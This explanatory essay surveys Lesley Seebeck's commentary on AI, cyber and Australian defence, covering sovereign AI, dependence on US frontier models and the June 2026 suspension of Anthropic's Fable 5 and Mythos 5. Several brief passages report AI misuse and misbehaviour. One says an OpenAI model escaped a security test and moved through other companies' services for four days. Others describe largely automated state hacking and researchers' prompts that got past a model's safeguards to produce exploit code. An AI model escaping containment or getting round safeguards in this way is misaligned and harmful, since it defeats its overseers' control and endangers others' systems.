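# Lesley Seebeck on artificial intelligence, Australian defence and national security

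## Who Lesley Seebeck is and where the writing on AI appears

Lesley Seebeck is an Australian strategist and former public servant who writes about technology, defence and government. She ran information technology at the national weather bureau, oversaw federal technology spending and led a university cyber institute before moving into consulting and commentary. Her essays usually discuss artificial intelligence (AI) as part of a larger argument about how a middle-sized country should handle technology that others invent, or about the cyber domain, meaning the digital networks, software and users that militaries treat as a field of operations alongside land, sea, air and space.

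Seebeck's signed essays on these subjects date mostly from 2019 to 2023. Since 2024, much of the relevant writing has appeared in a newsletter, now called Dead Reckoning, whose posts usually carry the publication's name rather than an author's. That makes it harder to say what Seebeck herself thinks about the AI of 2026.

### Career and business interests

The official record of Seebeck's career is clearest from 2014 onward. The Australian Department of Defence (2019) outlined her career when the defence minister announced her appointment to the Naval Shipbuilding Advisory Board, which advised on a $90 billion expansion of the navy. She was chief information officer of the Bureau of Meteorology from mid-2014 to late 2017, and in March 2017 she was named federal government chief information officer of the year. She then became chief investment and advisory officer at the Digital Transformation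 Agency, which helps federal departments put their services online. On 30 July 2018 she started as the first chief executive of the Cyber Institute at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. She has a doctorate in information technology and degrees in physics, business and defence studies.

Her job at the Digital Transformation Agency bears most directly on her later views about government and machines. According to iTnews' *DTA investment chief jumps to ANU*, her office tracked every federal technology project worth more than $10 million, including those officials rated high-risk. She held the post for only about nine months but had done related work before. iTnews' *BoM poaches Finance exec as new CIO* reports that she joined the Department of Finance in 2009, ran a branch there for technology skills and investment, and briefly acted as the government's chief information officer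 before the department abolished that role.

Her time inside the security agencies is less well documented. A biography at Policy Forum, a public policy site based at ANU, lists the Department of Defence, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the Office of National Assessments, which at the time wrote intelligence assessments for the prime minister, but it gives no dates or duties for any of them. Seebeck draws on a well-documented record when she writes about how government buys and runs technology, but her judgements of Defence and the intelligence agencies rest on experience of uncertain length and age.

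When she was appointed to ANU, Seebeck described cyber security as a field at the "intersection of people, technology, organisation, society, economics and security", OpenGov Asia reported. Most of her later complaints about Australian policy start from the belief that governments hand such a broad problem to the military and intelligence agencies.

Seebeck led the Cyber Institute until 2020, according to the dates in *Lesley Seebeck has a position (External Contributor) at Australian Strategic Policy Institute*, an entry in LittleSis, a public database of influential people. She is now an honorary professor at ANU and runs a private consulting practice, according to her profile at the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney. Her newsletter profile, reproduced in the *Dead Reckoning* entry of the newsletter directory Reletter, lists Geomastery Advisory and Statekraft as ventures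 she co-founded. Geomastery Advisory shares its name with the newsletter's web address and with the house byline on most of its posts.

So she has a commercial interest in the subject. Dead Reckoning's *The cyber strategy trap*, an August 2026 post, ends with a note that removes the paywall and offers paying supporters an early look at "playbooks" for practitioners. The first playbook covers how a firm can assess its own supply chain the way Defence, a major contractor or an investor would. The newsletter also publishes free studies of the supply chains behind particular naval drones, so the commentary and the playbooks partly overlap. Reletter puts the number of paying subscribers only in the tens, so subscription money can hardly be the motive. A readership among officials and defence firms is probably worth more to a consultant.

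This background is worth remembering when Seebeck urges more public investment in Australian technology, because consultants in the field may gain from such spending. It doesn't refute her arguments, and she gave the same advice in January 2020, when she worked for a university.

### The signed essays

Most of the early pieces appeared in The Strategist, the blog of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank partly funded by the Department of Defence. Opinions on the blog are those of their authors, not ASPI.

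*Why the fifth domain is different* (2019) is the essay that best explains Seebeck's other writing. The US Defense Department had adopted cyberspace as a domain of military operations in 2011, and NATO followed in 2016. Seebeck accepted the label but thought it misleading. Land, sea, air and space are natural, and armed forces adapt to them, whereas people built cyberspace, down to the cables and transistors, and keep rebuilding it. Seebeck therefore argued that a country should try to shape cyberspace to suit its interests as well as operate in it.

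Seebeck stated that technology companies in foreign countries do most of the designing, funding and building, for commercial reasons. Advice to be an architect is therefore of limited use to a country that owns few of those companies. Two further essays address this problem. *Models of Technological Innovation* (2020) describes Australia as a "technology taker", a country that uses what others make and tends to absorb their outlook with it. *Avoiding the technology trap*, which the site Open Forum republished from The Strategist, answers a speech in which then prime minister Scott Morrison said Australia needed only to be the best at adopting technology. Seebeck replied that adoption has its place but cannot be the main policy.

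Over the next two years, Seebeck's writing turned toward conflict short of war. In June 2021, Open Forum published *Adventures in the grey zone*, about hostile activity between peace and open fighting. In 2022 it published a proposal for an Indo-Pacific centre to track hybrid threats, which mix military and non-military pressure. Two more essays that year, *Losing trust in the digital world* and *Cyberworld*, returned to digital systems and how governments think about them.

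AI became more prominent in Seebeck's writing in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. *Cyber and the seven questions posed by the Defence Strategic Review* (2023) appeared at Strategic Analysis Australia, a small research group founded by former ASPI analysts, and criticised the government's newly published review of its defence posture. It is the most substantial signed statement of Seebeck's views on AI and the military, but it is more than three years old, and the example of AI it names is ChatGPT in its first months.

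### The newsletter and its unsigned essays

The newsletter began in 2024 as GeoMissives and took the name Dead Reckoning in 2026. Reletter's directory entry lists two writers, Seebeck and Christopher Lyon, and according to Seebeck's profile there, she now posts mostly at Dead Reckoning. The newsletter describes itself as offering "named authorship", but most bylines in its archive are not people's names. Of the eleven analysis posts that Geomastery lists between July and December 2024, ten carry the house name and one, *Lessons of Preparedness, Compression and Escalation*, of 14 October, is signed by Seebeck. The longer "deep dives" also carry the house name, except for one by an outside contributor, the former ASPI fellow Rod Lyon. They include a post of 6 December 2024 on what Geomastery calls computing competitiveness, which is about compute, the chips and data centres that developers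 need to train and run AI models.

*AI: Differentiating Between Flavours*, the newsletter's own post of 20 November 2024, is the earliest piece in that archive with AI in its title. According to its summary line, people too often treat AI as an umbrella term, "uncaring of the detail beneath". It suggests that governments, businesses and citizens need to look past the label to benefit from AI.

The complaint is fair, and it applies to these texts too, because "AI" means different things in them. In *Avoiding the technology trap* it refers to components that vendors build into their products, out of the buyer's sight. In the 2023 essay it covers "emerging forms" such as ChatGPT, which writes text on request. By 2026, in the newsletter, it means systems that also act on a user's behalf. These differences have practical consequences for a government. An official can check a fixed formula by hand,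 but a program that learned from past cases to sort new ones may produce a score that nobody in the office can explain. A language model writes fluently whether or not it is right, and a system that acts can do damage before anyone reads its output. A single rule for "AI" would fit some of these badly. One summary line published under a house name is not enough to show how Seebeck would distinguish between them.

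Authorship is hardest to establish for Geomastery's *Threat, tool, temptation*, the newsletter's fullest treatment of AI and the state. The text does not name its writer. A footnote refers to events of 13 June 2026, so the essay dates from after that day. The writer, who uses the first person throughout, has sat through cyber briefings for the better part of two decades, works with AI every day and belongs to a start-up. Those details would fit Seebeck, as would the essay's central worry about models that embed other people's values, since *Avoiding the technology trap* makes nearly the same point about vendors' software. But colleagues who share a newsletter often share its themes, and Geomastery has published outside work before. It is safest to attribute the essay to Dead Reckoning and to treat it as evidence of her colleagues' views more than of her own. The same applies to *The cyber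 strategy trap*.

### Australian institutions and terms

Australians commonly use "Defence" to mean both the Department of Defence, which is the civilian ministry, and the Australian Defence Force, which consists of the navy, army and air force. A civilian secretary and a military chief run the two jointly under the minister. The Defence Strategic Review, whose public version appeared in April 2023, and the 2024 National Defence Strategy set Defence's recent direction. These plans contain no single large AI programme. Turillazzi explains in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* that Defence pays for AI largely through the same channels that fund communications links, data infrastructure and command systems. Outsiders have no obvious budget line to consult to find out how much Defence spends on AI, or how well it spends the money.

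The United States Studies Centre's *Secrecy, sovereignty and sharing* (2023) examines how the ten agencies of Australia's National Intelligence Community work with data and new technology. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the most important of them for AI, intercepts foreign communications, conducts cyber operations abroad and helps to protect Australian networks. It answers to the defence minister but is separate from the Defence Department. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) deals with espionage, sabotage and terrorism at home. The Office of National Intelligence, which replaced the Office of National Assessments in 2018, coordinates the community and writes assessments for the prime minister.

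Other departments handle civilian policy on AI and cyber security. The Department of Home Affairs manages the national cyber security strategy, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet houses an Office of AI, which the government announced on 15 July 2026. Dead Reckoning objects that the use of AI in cyber defence fits neither body, because it is too operational for the new office and too structural for Home Affairs.

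Australia's main ally is the United States. The ANZUS treaty of 1951 commits the two countries to consult when either is under threat and to act against a common danger, but does not specify how. Australia also shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand through the Five Eyes arrangement. AUKUS, which Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, has two parts. Pillar One is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar Two covers joint work on advanced military technology, including AI.

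A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. It can do many kinds of work, unlike a program built for one job, such as reading satellite images, and it leaves the frontier when better models overtake it. Merchant (2026) points out in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* that only the United States and China develop such models. In practice, Australia relies on the American ones. The alternative is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run or control without another state's permission. Writers differ on how much control the term requires, and only some of them count a foreign model running in a Sydney data centre.

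### Readiness, dependence and state power

This writing addresses three main questions. The signed 2023 essay is about whether Defence and the intelligence agencies can make good use of AI with their present structures, skills and ideas about war. The essays on technology-taking concern Australia's dependence on foreign technology, and what the country could still do if a foreign company or government changed the terms of supply or ended it. *Threat, tool, temptation* is about the state's power over its own citizens. It starts from Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that raised false welfare debts, and considers what should restrain a government when AI makes it cheaper to watch people and decide their cases.

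The answers conflict. The quickest way for Defence to become ready is to buy American frontier models, which deepens the dependence. Building systems in Australia would reduce it, but would give the government its own tools, which it could use against the public.

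## Are Australia's defence and intelligence agencies ready for AI?

Seebeck argued in her signed May 2023 essay on the Defence Strategic Review that Australia's defence and intelligence agencies were not ready for AI. She wrote that technology companies, banks and universities were all working out how digital tools such as ChatGPT would affect them, while Defence still ran on ideas and structures from the 1990s. Most of the essay deals with cyber, where she had something definite in the Review to criticise.

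Seebeck accepted that the public text, a rewrite of a classified report, might be deliberately vague, but she did not think this excused it. She argued that taxpayers have a right to a coherent account of what they are paying for, and that companies and foreign governments read such documents as signals.

### Cyber as a domain

The Review says several times that the armed forces must operate across all five domains as one integrated force. Seebeck rejected the implication that the domains are equal. She had argued in 2019 that people keep rebuilding cyberspace, and she later added that it has three layers: physical infrastructure, which mostly belongs to civilians; software; and the people who use the systems and interpret what they see there. A military cyber unit therefore works on networks that phone companies, software vendors and millions of users change every day. The other four domains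 also depend on cyber, since ships, aircraft and satellites need data and code.

The comparison causes practical problems when planners try to build on it. The Review proposed designing the Australian Defence Force around cyber and other capabilities. Seebeck found this hard to picture without a concept of operations, a detailed account of how forces would fight with the tools they have. She expected that without one, Defence would keep adding cyber afterwards, when secure information and hardened equipment should be part of the original design.

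She also saw little value in cyber attacks in battle. Commanders in Ukraine preferred bombardment because it is more predictable and better understood, and an enemy can't pick it up and send it back, as it might with malware. She thought cyber was useful in war mainly for intelligence, counter-intelligence and confusing the enemy. By October 2024 she had developed this into a broader theory in *Warfare and competition from 2024 on* (Seebeck, 2024), which described conventional, nuclear and cyber warfare as three strategic domains that increasingly entangle one another, so that conflict never quite stops.

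American writers had raised the same objection to the label. The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain*, from 2021, called the classification "fatally flawed", partly because it defines cyber too narrowly. The strategic theorist Colin Gray disagreed, arguing that the general theory of strategy applies to cyber as the "fifth geography of war", even though cyber power cannot generate physical force. A planner can agree with Gray that every operation needs a purpose and a link between means and ends, and also with Seebeck that civilians own most of the means. But the two views conflict over deterrence, because Seebeck thought that deterrence as strategists usually understand it made no sense in cyberspace.

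### Whether threats can deter a cyber attack

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, either by threatening punishment or by making an attack look likely to fail (denial). Both depend on what the opponent believes. Seebeck argued that cyber attackers exploit whatever they find among a vast and constantly changing set of openings, and that the victim usually faces a fait accompli. Because attackers hide, the victim struggles to know whom to punish, and signals of resolve have little effect. She therefore doubted the Review's warning that an adversary could coerce Australia through cyber attacks. In her view, Ukraine had shown that stronger civilian skills and infrastructure were the best protection, and that military means were much less important.

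A good reply can start from Seebeck's earlier work. The Strategist's *Zeroing in on the grey zone in the Indo-Pacific* (2021), which matches a piece that Open Forum ran under her name the next day, says that states turn to hostile acts short of war when they judge that they can avoid detection, retribution or escalation. If that is right, fear of retribution already restrains those states from acts that would bring an armed response. Deterrence could then fail against theft and espionage but still prevent an attack that would black out a city. A government can also respond to a cyber attack with sanctions or military force, and it can threaten either without revealing a secret cyber tool. Seebeck's preferred remedy, civilian resilience, is a form of deterrence by denial if attackers notice that their efforts gain them little.

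Events since 2023 don't settle the matter. Attribution has become more routine, and in July 2026 Australia's allies and partners published a joint advisory on how Russian state actors scan networks for badly configured equipment. Yet a month earlier the head of ASIO disclosed that an intruder was inside a critical-infrastructure provider and preparing for sabotage, as Dead Reckoning recounts in *The cyber strategy trap*. Public exposure doesn't keep intruders out. An intruder who prepares sabotage but holds back may have been deterred, or may be saving the access for a war.

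AI strengthens Seebeck's side of this argument. Dead Reckoning's post argues that the need for skilled, patient human operators used to limit how many such campaigns a state could run, and that AI removes this limit. It cites a probably Chinese campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which 80 to 90 per cent of the work was automated. It also describes an OpenAI model that escaped from a security test in July 2026 and moved through other companies' services for four days. Nobody ordered that intrusion, so no threat of punishment could have deterred it. The same developments weaken her low estimate of cyber attacks in battle, which she based on a war in which people still did most of the hacking.

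### REDSPICE and the intelligence agencies' hold on cyber policy

The largest sum in the 2023 essay is A$9.9 billion for REDSPICE, an expansion of ASD over the ten years to 2032. Seebeck said it was hard to judge what the money would achieve. She was unsure whether all of it existed, since Australian budgets cover only about four years and a government can announce a ten-year figure without allocating money for the later years. ASD also had trouble recruiting and keeping staff. Security clearances slowed hiring, and private firms wanted the same experienced people.

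These are reasons for doubt, but the essay has no evidence that ASD wasted anything. Its deeper complaint is about who controls cyber. Seebeck expected the intelligence agencies to keep dominating it and to use it mainly as an intelligence tool, which would weaken public accountability and perhaps the country's resilience. She had made a related case two months earlier in The Strategist's *Getting cybersecurity right requires a change of mindset* (2023), which Open Forum's list links to her. It complains that the benefits of Five Eyes membership stay "deep within the well" of the intelligence community while relations with Australian companies lag. It also warns that putting operations, policy and advice together in Home Affairs would leave fewer people in a position to disagree.

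More money alone would not fix this. In *Breaking cyber's endless loop*, Seebeck (2023) argued that rising pay can lead agencies and firms to bid against each other for the same scarce people, and that funding tied to compliance encourages organisations to pass their risks to someone else. One of her remedies was a board, based on an American model, that would investigate major cyber incidents without assigning blame and publish the lessons. The board would need the power to criticise government too. Later evidence in the newsletter fits her argument. Home Affairs reported that it had delivered all 60 first-stage initiatives of the 2023 cyber strategy on time and on budget, but conceded in its own assessment that compliance reporting was drawing cyber staff away from incident response.

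The case for the agencies is that they hold the secret information and many of the skilled people, while a civilian body would start with little of either. Open Forum's *The future of cyber-security* (2023) called for cyber to be at the centre of national security and treated as seriously as the Review treated military capability. Seebeck worried that treating the problem as a security matter already crowded out other ways of thinking about it.

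Her essay puts seven questions to government, here in shortened form:

1. How can Australia reimagine Defence and its functions in an age of fast-changing digital tools?
2. What ways of working, financial rules, governance, resourcing and skills would suit Defence to this century?
3. How will government protect transparency, accountability and privacy while it sees cyber mainly through intelligence and secrecy?
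4. What strategy would suit cyber and its interaction with conventional war?
5. What military concept of operations does cyber need, and should civilians outside Defence run some cyber and influence work?
6. How, to what end and through which agency will Australia act in the grey zone?
7. Can the country afford to wait for the next round of planning, in 2024?

Seebeck mentions AI in the first question and again only in a brief complaint that the Review did not adequately address the changes AI could make possible. She doesn't say which Defence jobs AI would change, or which units should shrink or grow as a result. The essay identifies a real omission but offers no alternative plan that anyone could cost or test.

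Seebeck has outside support on the grey zone. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Nothing becomes a General more than to anticipate the Enemy's plans* finds the Review preoccupied with combat and notes that the military's Information Warfare Division has become the Cyber Warfare Division. It says the change removed a logical place for psychological operations and deception. Seebeck would probably have put much of that work outside the armed forces, because she thought broad information campaigns were too politically risky for them to run.

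In an essay published by Strategic Analysis Australia in June 2024, Seebeck asked whether Australia was ready for conflict and answered "Briefly: no", because the new National Defence Strategy still assumed the world order of earlier decades. She asked in the subtitle of her October newsletter post, *Lessons of Preparedness, Compression and Escalation*, how many steps ahead Australia needs to plan and how many it might be behind.

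### What AI could do for intelligence analysis

The Geomastery newsletter's *Threat, tool, temptation* makes the most optimistic claim about AI in this body of writing. It calls AI the first technology in generations to favour the side with less labour, which suits a country with a small population and public service. A team of five can manage intelligence work that once needed "floors of analysts". AI can sort threats and signals by urgency all the time, and defenders can respond to automated attacks at the same speed.

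The essay cites no agency, task or trial to support its claim about the team of five, which is much more believable for some tasks than for others. If the people on those floors mostly translated intercepts and sorted reports, software can take over much of the work, and a linguist can check samples. The claim is less believable if they judged what foreign leaders intend, because a small team that reads only machine summaries may never learn what the summaries left out. The newsletter warns that officials who let a model write the brief will in time struggle to tell whether it is wrong. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, a study of American intelligence by a Washington think tank, likewise expects AI to free analysts for higher-level work but finds obstacles in the data, the algorithms and the analysts themselves.

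Australian agencies seem to be at an early stage of using AI. The 2024 Independent Intelligence Review found that they use it mostly for collection and for tasks such as triage and translation, according to The Strategist's *AI is reshaping security, and the intelligence review sets good direction* (2025). The review judged the agencies highly capable and performing well, and most of its 67 recommendations are for modest adjustments.

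That verdict is the best official evidence against the charge that the agencies are unready, but an agency can do its present job well and still be slow to change. The review reported practical and cultural barriers to adopting data and technology. It recommended largely organisational remedies: a plan for moving to a top-secret cloud, better catalogues of the agencies' data, and AI training for senior officers across the whole intelligence community. It also recommended that the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, a watchdog over security laws, examine how the agencies use AI. The reviewers came close to admitting that the agencies will not be fully ready when a crisis or conflict starts, since they expected most adaptation to happen during it rather than before it.

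The review and Seebeck agree on much of what needs to change but disagree about how far the changes should go. American experience tends to support her view. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, argues in a policy brief that US intelligence will need "much more than simply using new algorithms", including a new organisation, culture and workforce.

### Buying equipment without reorganising Defence

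The government's most visible effort to prepare the armed forces for AI is its funding for uncrewed and autonomous systems. The 2026 National Defence Strategy allocates up to A$15 billion to these systems over ten years, including A$4.5 billion for use at sea, according to The Strategist's *Autonomous, sovereign, ready* (2026). The total doesn't measure spending on AI, because a boat that a sailor steers by remote control also counts as uncrewed.

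The article's writer works for SNC, a company that sells uncrewed vessels, and has an obvious interest in faster orders, but the argument is still worth considering. The writer argues that Defence can avoid long integration programmes by buying open-architecture systems, which follow common technical standards and so fit into its existing equipment. SNC's own vessel can go from design to deployment in under a year. The writer sees delay as the main danger, because machines bought slowly may be out of date before the first unit can use them.

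Seebeck agrees about the delay but blames the organisation for it. In 2024 she gave the example of ASCA, a Defence body for bringing new technology into service, which spent months choosing a supplier for a handful of drones for the existing force. She also thought that Defence talked to industry more than it listened, and that many of the necessary reforms were the responsibility of other departments and needed the prime minister's support. The company partly accepts her point, since it proposes that Defence judge purchases by speed, modularity and proof in operations, which would change how the department buys.

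Seebeck used SpaceX as her model of a learning organisation. In *Breaking the suspended animation of defence innovation*, Seebeck (2023) told officials to replay the moment in April 2023 when the company's Starship rocket exploded, because SpaceX learns from such failures. A month later, in *Apply, pace & learn*, Seebeck (2023) cautioned that ministers don't change anything by borrowing the technology industry's slogans. The comparison has limits, since an armed force cannot treat losses in battle as test flights. But it can accept failures in cheap drones if it orders them in small batches and each batch improves on the last, which a single large order would not allow.

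The war in Ukraine offers some support to both sides. According to Seebeck, drones on land made artillery, missiles and electronic warfare more effective without replacing them. At sea, drones helped Ukraine clear the Russian navy from the Black Sea. But Ukraine had been adapting under Russian attack for years, with help from volunteers and private companies, so its results are weak evidence of what the same drones would do for a peacetime defence department.

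Some Australian commentators doubt that much has changed. In October 2024 Michael Shoebridge, writing for Strategic Analysis Australia, accused Defence of recycling its announcements about autonomy. The group also ran a headline on the 2026 strategy saying that the world has changed but Australia's defence plans haven't. Strategic Analysis Australia also publishes Seebeck, so its criticism is hardly independent confirmation.

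Whether Defence can buy first and reorganise later probably depends on the job. An uncrewed boat monitoring one of the 15 undersea cables that carry roughly 99 per cent of Australia's internet traffic can report to the same headquarters as a crewed patrol vessel. However, software that identifies targets or speeds up command decisions changes who decides and how long they have to think. Turillazzi expects AI to strengthen deterrence but also to create new risks of escalation. Before relying on targeting or command software, Defence has to settle which decisions officers will keep and train them to overrule the software. It also has to retest the software after each update.

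## What Australia risks by relying on foreign AI

American companies decide when to update most of the advanced AI that Australian agencies use, and the US government can order them to stop supplying it. Geomastery's *Threat, tool, temptation* treats this as part of "near-total dependence". Foreign companies own Australia's cloud services and make its frontier models, chips, operating systems and online platforms, and the essay also lists the national intelligence systems. Most of that control lies with one ally, the United States. The essay calls Australia a "tenant nation", comfortable in its premises but with no equity in them.

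The essay accepts that buying technology was arguably rational while the alliance looked unconditional, but argues that this changed when Washington reviewed AUKUS against an "America First" test and pressed allies to lift defence spending toward 3.5 per cent of GDP. Those events show that Washington is bargaining harder with its allies, but they are weaker evidence that it would withhold software from one that pays.

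Seebeck had raised the same worry under her own name in January 2020, when she wrote that relying on American technology might become more precarious because of the volatility Donald Trump had brought to the relationship. She noted that Australia had excluded the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network without investing much in an industry that could offer an alternative. In *Avoiding the technology trap*, published at Open Forum, she described how a buyer becomes captive to a supplier. The buyer ties more of its work to that supplier until leaving costs too much, while its staff lose the skills that would help it bargain. The supplier can then raise prices or pass on outdated products.

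Seebeck saw the ability to design, develop and implement technology as a key measure of sovereignty, but she rejected a purely nationalist approach. She wanted Australia to build up strategic niches, as Israel has in defence and the Netherlands in farming. Such a policy is harder for AI because Australia imports the chips it needs for compute.

The kind of capture Seebeck described takes years, and an attentive buyer can see it coming. By contrast, Australian users lost access to an AI model overnight in June 2026.

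### The June 2026 access order

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cyber security.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday in Washington, which was Saturday morning in Sydney. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) confirms that citizens of allied countries had no exemption. Anthropic could not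 reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, while its older models kept working.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the weakness in its safeguards, though it also reports that US Commerce Department testers found them extraordinarily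 strong.

On 26 June the US government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. Australian users got back a somewhat more restrictive product, on terms that Anthropic had settled with Washington.

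The practical damage was probably small, because few organisations can have come to depend on a model within three days. The United States Studies Centre reports that Defence Minister Richard Marles called the controls "teething problems". The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that a country either has this kind of access or doesn't, with no gradual decline. That was true of Fable 5, but customers could still use Anthropic's previous models.

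They might have no such fallback next time. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, academics at the Queensland University of Technology, argue that the precedent extends to any frontier model hosted in the United States. They acknowledge a legal debate over whether using a model remotely counts as an export, but expect the US government to change the regulations if a challenge succeeds.

### Testing a tool in a Sydney data centre

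*Threat, tool, temptation* ends with tests for government instead of the usual recommendations. The sovereignty test is whether government is honest about the difference between hosting a system on Australian soil and being able to "build, fix, audit, or refuse it". The alliance test is what Australia could do on the day a critical dependency is unavailable. The essay does not apply either test to a particular system.

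Suppose an intelligence agency has a tool that sorts intercepted messages and drafts summaries for its analysts. The tool runs an American frontier model in a Sydney data centre, cleared staff operate it, and no data leaves the country. What happens to the tool depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds.

| Question | The American supplier runs the model in Sydney | The agency holds a copy on its own servers |
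|---|---|---|
| Can Australia build it? | No | No |
| Can Australia fix it? | The agency can repair its own software, but needs the supplier to change the model | The agency may be able to adjust the model, but still needs the supplier for new versions |
| Can Australia audit it? | The agency can test the model's answers | The agency can also examine the weights, but may know little about the training data |
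| Can Australia refuse it? | The agency can stop using the tool, but may have to accept updates | The agency can reject an update and keep the old version |
| What happens if supply stops? | The tool stops unless a second model is ready | The tool keeps working but falls behind |

Real arrangements mostly resemble the middle column. Merchant notes that Amazon Web Services will operate Australia's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, which should open in 2027, and that the government has no alternative platform at that classification. Austrade's *Global AI leaders bet on Australia’s success* describes a planned OpenAI and NEXTDC campus in Western Sydney as a "sovereign" facility. NEXTDC, an Australian company, would own the building, but American companies would control the service. Merchant points out that Microsoft's cloud infrastructure will serve OpenAI's models there.

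A local copy offers more protection, but it soon becomes outdated. Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* warns that Australia could negotiate perfect access to a model, only for a successor to replace it within six months. American law may also apply to a copy held abroad. Lutnick's notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended licence requirements for export and also for "reexport" and "in-country transfer", which cover passing on a controlled item after it has left the United States.

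The agency could also make itself more dependent by improving the tool. If it trained the model further on years of secret Australian intelligence, it could still restrict who saw the original files, but the resulting skill would be in a model whose foundation belongs to someone else. It might also have to repeat the training when the supplier moved to a new version. This is an example of Seebeck's capture problem, and the use of classified data would make it even harder to leave the supplier.

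The alliance test is more useful than the sovereignty test to an official with a budget, because an agency can keep a second model on its own servers, practise switching to it and retain enough linguists to cope with a short disruption. The sovereignty test is harder to pass, since even an Australian-made model would need American-designed chips. It works better as four separate measures than as a single pass-or-fail test.

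Officials have asked for more than local hosting. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reports that Chris Crozier, Defence's chief AI and information officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that Defence couldn't rely on offshore technology when "someone can have a bad day and turn it off". He wanted the compute, applications, data and decision-making all in Australia. Abigail Bradshaw, the head of ASD, said its access to the best models was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Hosting the model in Sydney would keep it available if a cable were cut, but Australia would also need to control the copy to be protected from an order to the supplier.

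### Building Australian models behind the frontier

The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) argues that a capable domestic model would be useful even if it couldn't match the American ones, because losing access to foreign AI would be something that "inconveniences" the country rather than "incapacitates" it. Its example is Mistral, a French company that three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in 2023. Two years later the French armed forces ministry signed an agreement for Mistral's services, on condition that everything ran on French-controlled infrastructure and the data stayed under French jurisdiction.

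The article proposes that Canberra take an equity stake in an Australian developer and become its main customer. Foreign companies that build data centres would have to reserve some of their computing power for Australia, much as the country keeps a fuel reserve. Hyland-Wood and colleagues would build on open models, which anyone can download and run, and cite Switzerland's Apertus as an example of what open development can produce.

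Building AI in Australia has political support. Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's July 2026 call for "designing it, making it, building the capability right here". Local technology companies, which would be in line for government contracts, also support it. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reports that they told a Senate committee in October that government should buy Australian AI even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements.

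### Negotiating assured access

Merchant thinks Australia cannot escape dependence and should negotiate better terms. It should ask Washington for an exemption from export controls on frontier models. The United States set a precedent under AUKUS when it certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and then allowed licence-free defence trade. Australia should also ask the AI companies for new models as soon as American customers get them, including versions for classified systems. Data centre operators would guarantee capacity and prices for sensitive work in return for planning approvals and grid connections.

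Australia could offer minerals in exchange, such as gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. Merchant projects that Australia could supply about 55 per cent of the gallium mined and refined outside China, provided that a second Western Australian refinery joins the first. Public agreements would also make it politically damaging for Washington to cut off a partner whose value it had just affirmed.

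A general exemption for Australians might not have kept their access open during the June shutdown, because Anthropic could not tell its Australian users from anyone else. Named organisations are easier to exempt, as the early return of Mythos 5 to approved American bodies showed. An agreement that listed ASD and power grid operators would probably be more useful than a broad promise to Australian customers.

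The Strategist's June article doubts that such bargains would hold, because Australia's minerals and sites are valuable but do not compel the owners of frontier models to reciprocate. The article responds to the Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026), which assesses a country's position across 103 AI capabilities instead of declaring it sovereign or not. Merchant herself notes that Washington was able to suspend its technology agreement with Britain because the deal depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, so she wants Australia's version to stand alone.

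### Becoming a computing hub for allies

A third proposal would make Australia useful to the companies that train AI. *Stability, alliances and renewables* (2025), published in The Strategist, argues that there is "no prize for second place" in building models, but that every developer needs power, land and chips. Australia can offer political stability, the rule of law and renewable energy. The Gulf states also have energy but are a riskier place for critical computing, according to the article. It describes a "silicon spine" of data centres that would make allies value Australia's security, as dependence on Taiwan's chip industry is supposed to deter an attack there.

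Merchant adds that Australia should host training, because many countries already host inference (running a finished model to answer users). American cloud companies have disclosed commitments of about US$16.5 billion in Australia, compared with US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$36.2 billion in India. Training sites are scarcer, and a new data centre in Virginia can wait four to seven years for a grid connection. A company that had installed expensive hardware in Australia could not easily leave.

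Marles has adopted much of this case and told Anthropic he wanted it to find a "second home" in Australia. The company's first long-term lease in the country is for a data centre west of Brisbane that will run Claude, according to The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026). The data centre therefore adds to the kind of capacity Merchant considers least scarce.

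### Cost, performance and the chance of another cut-off

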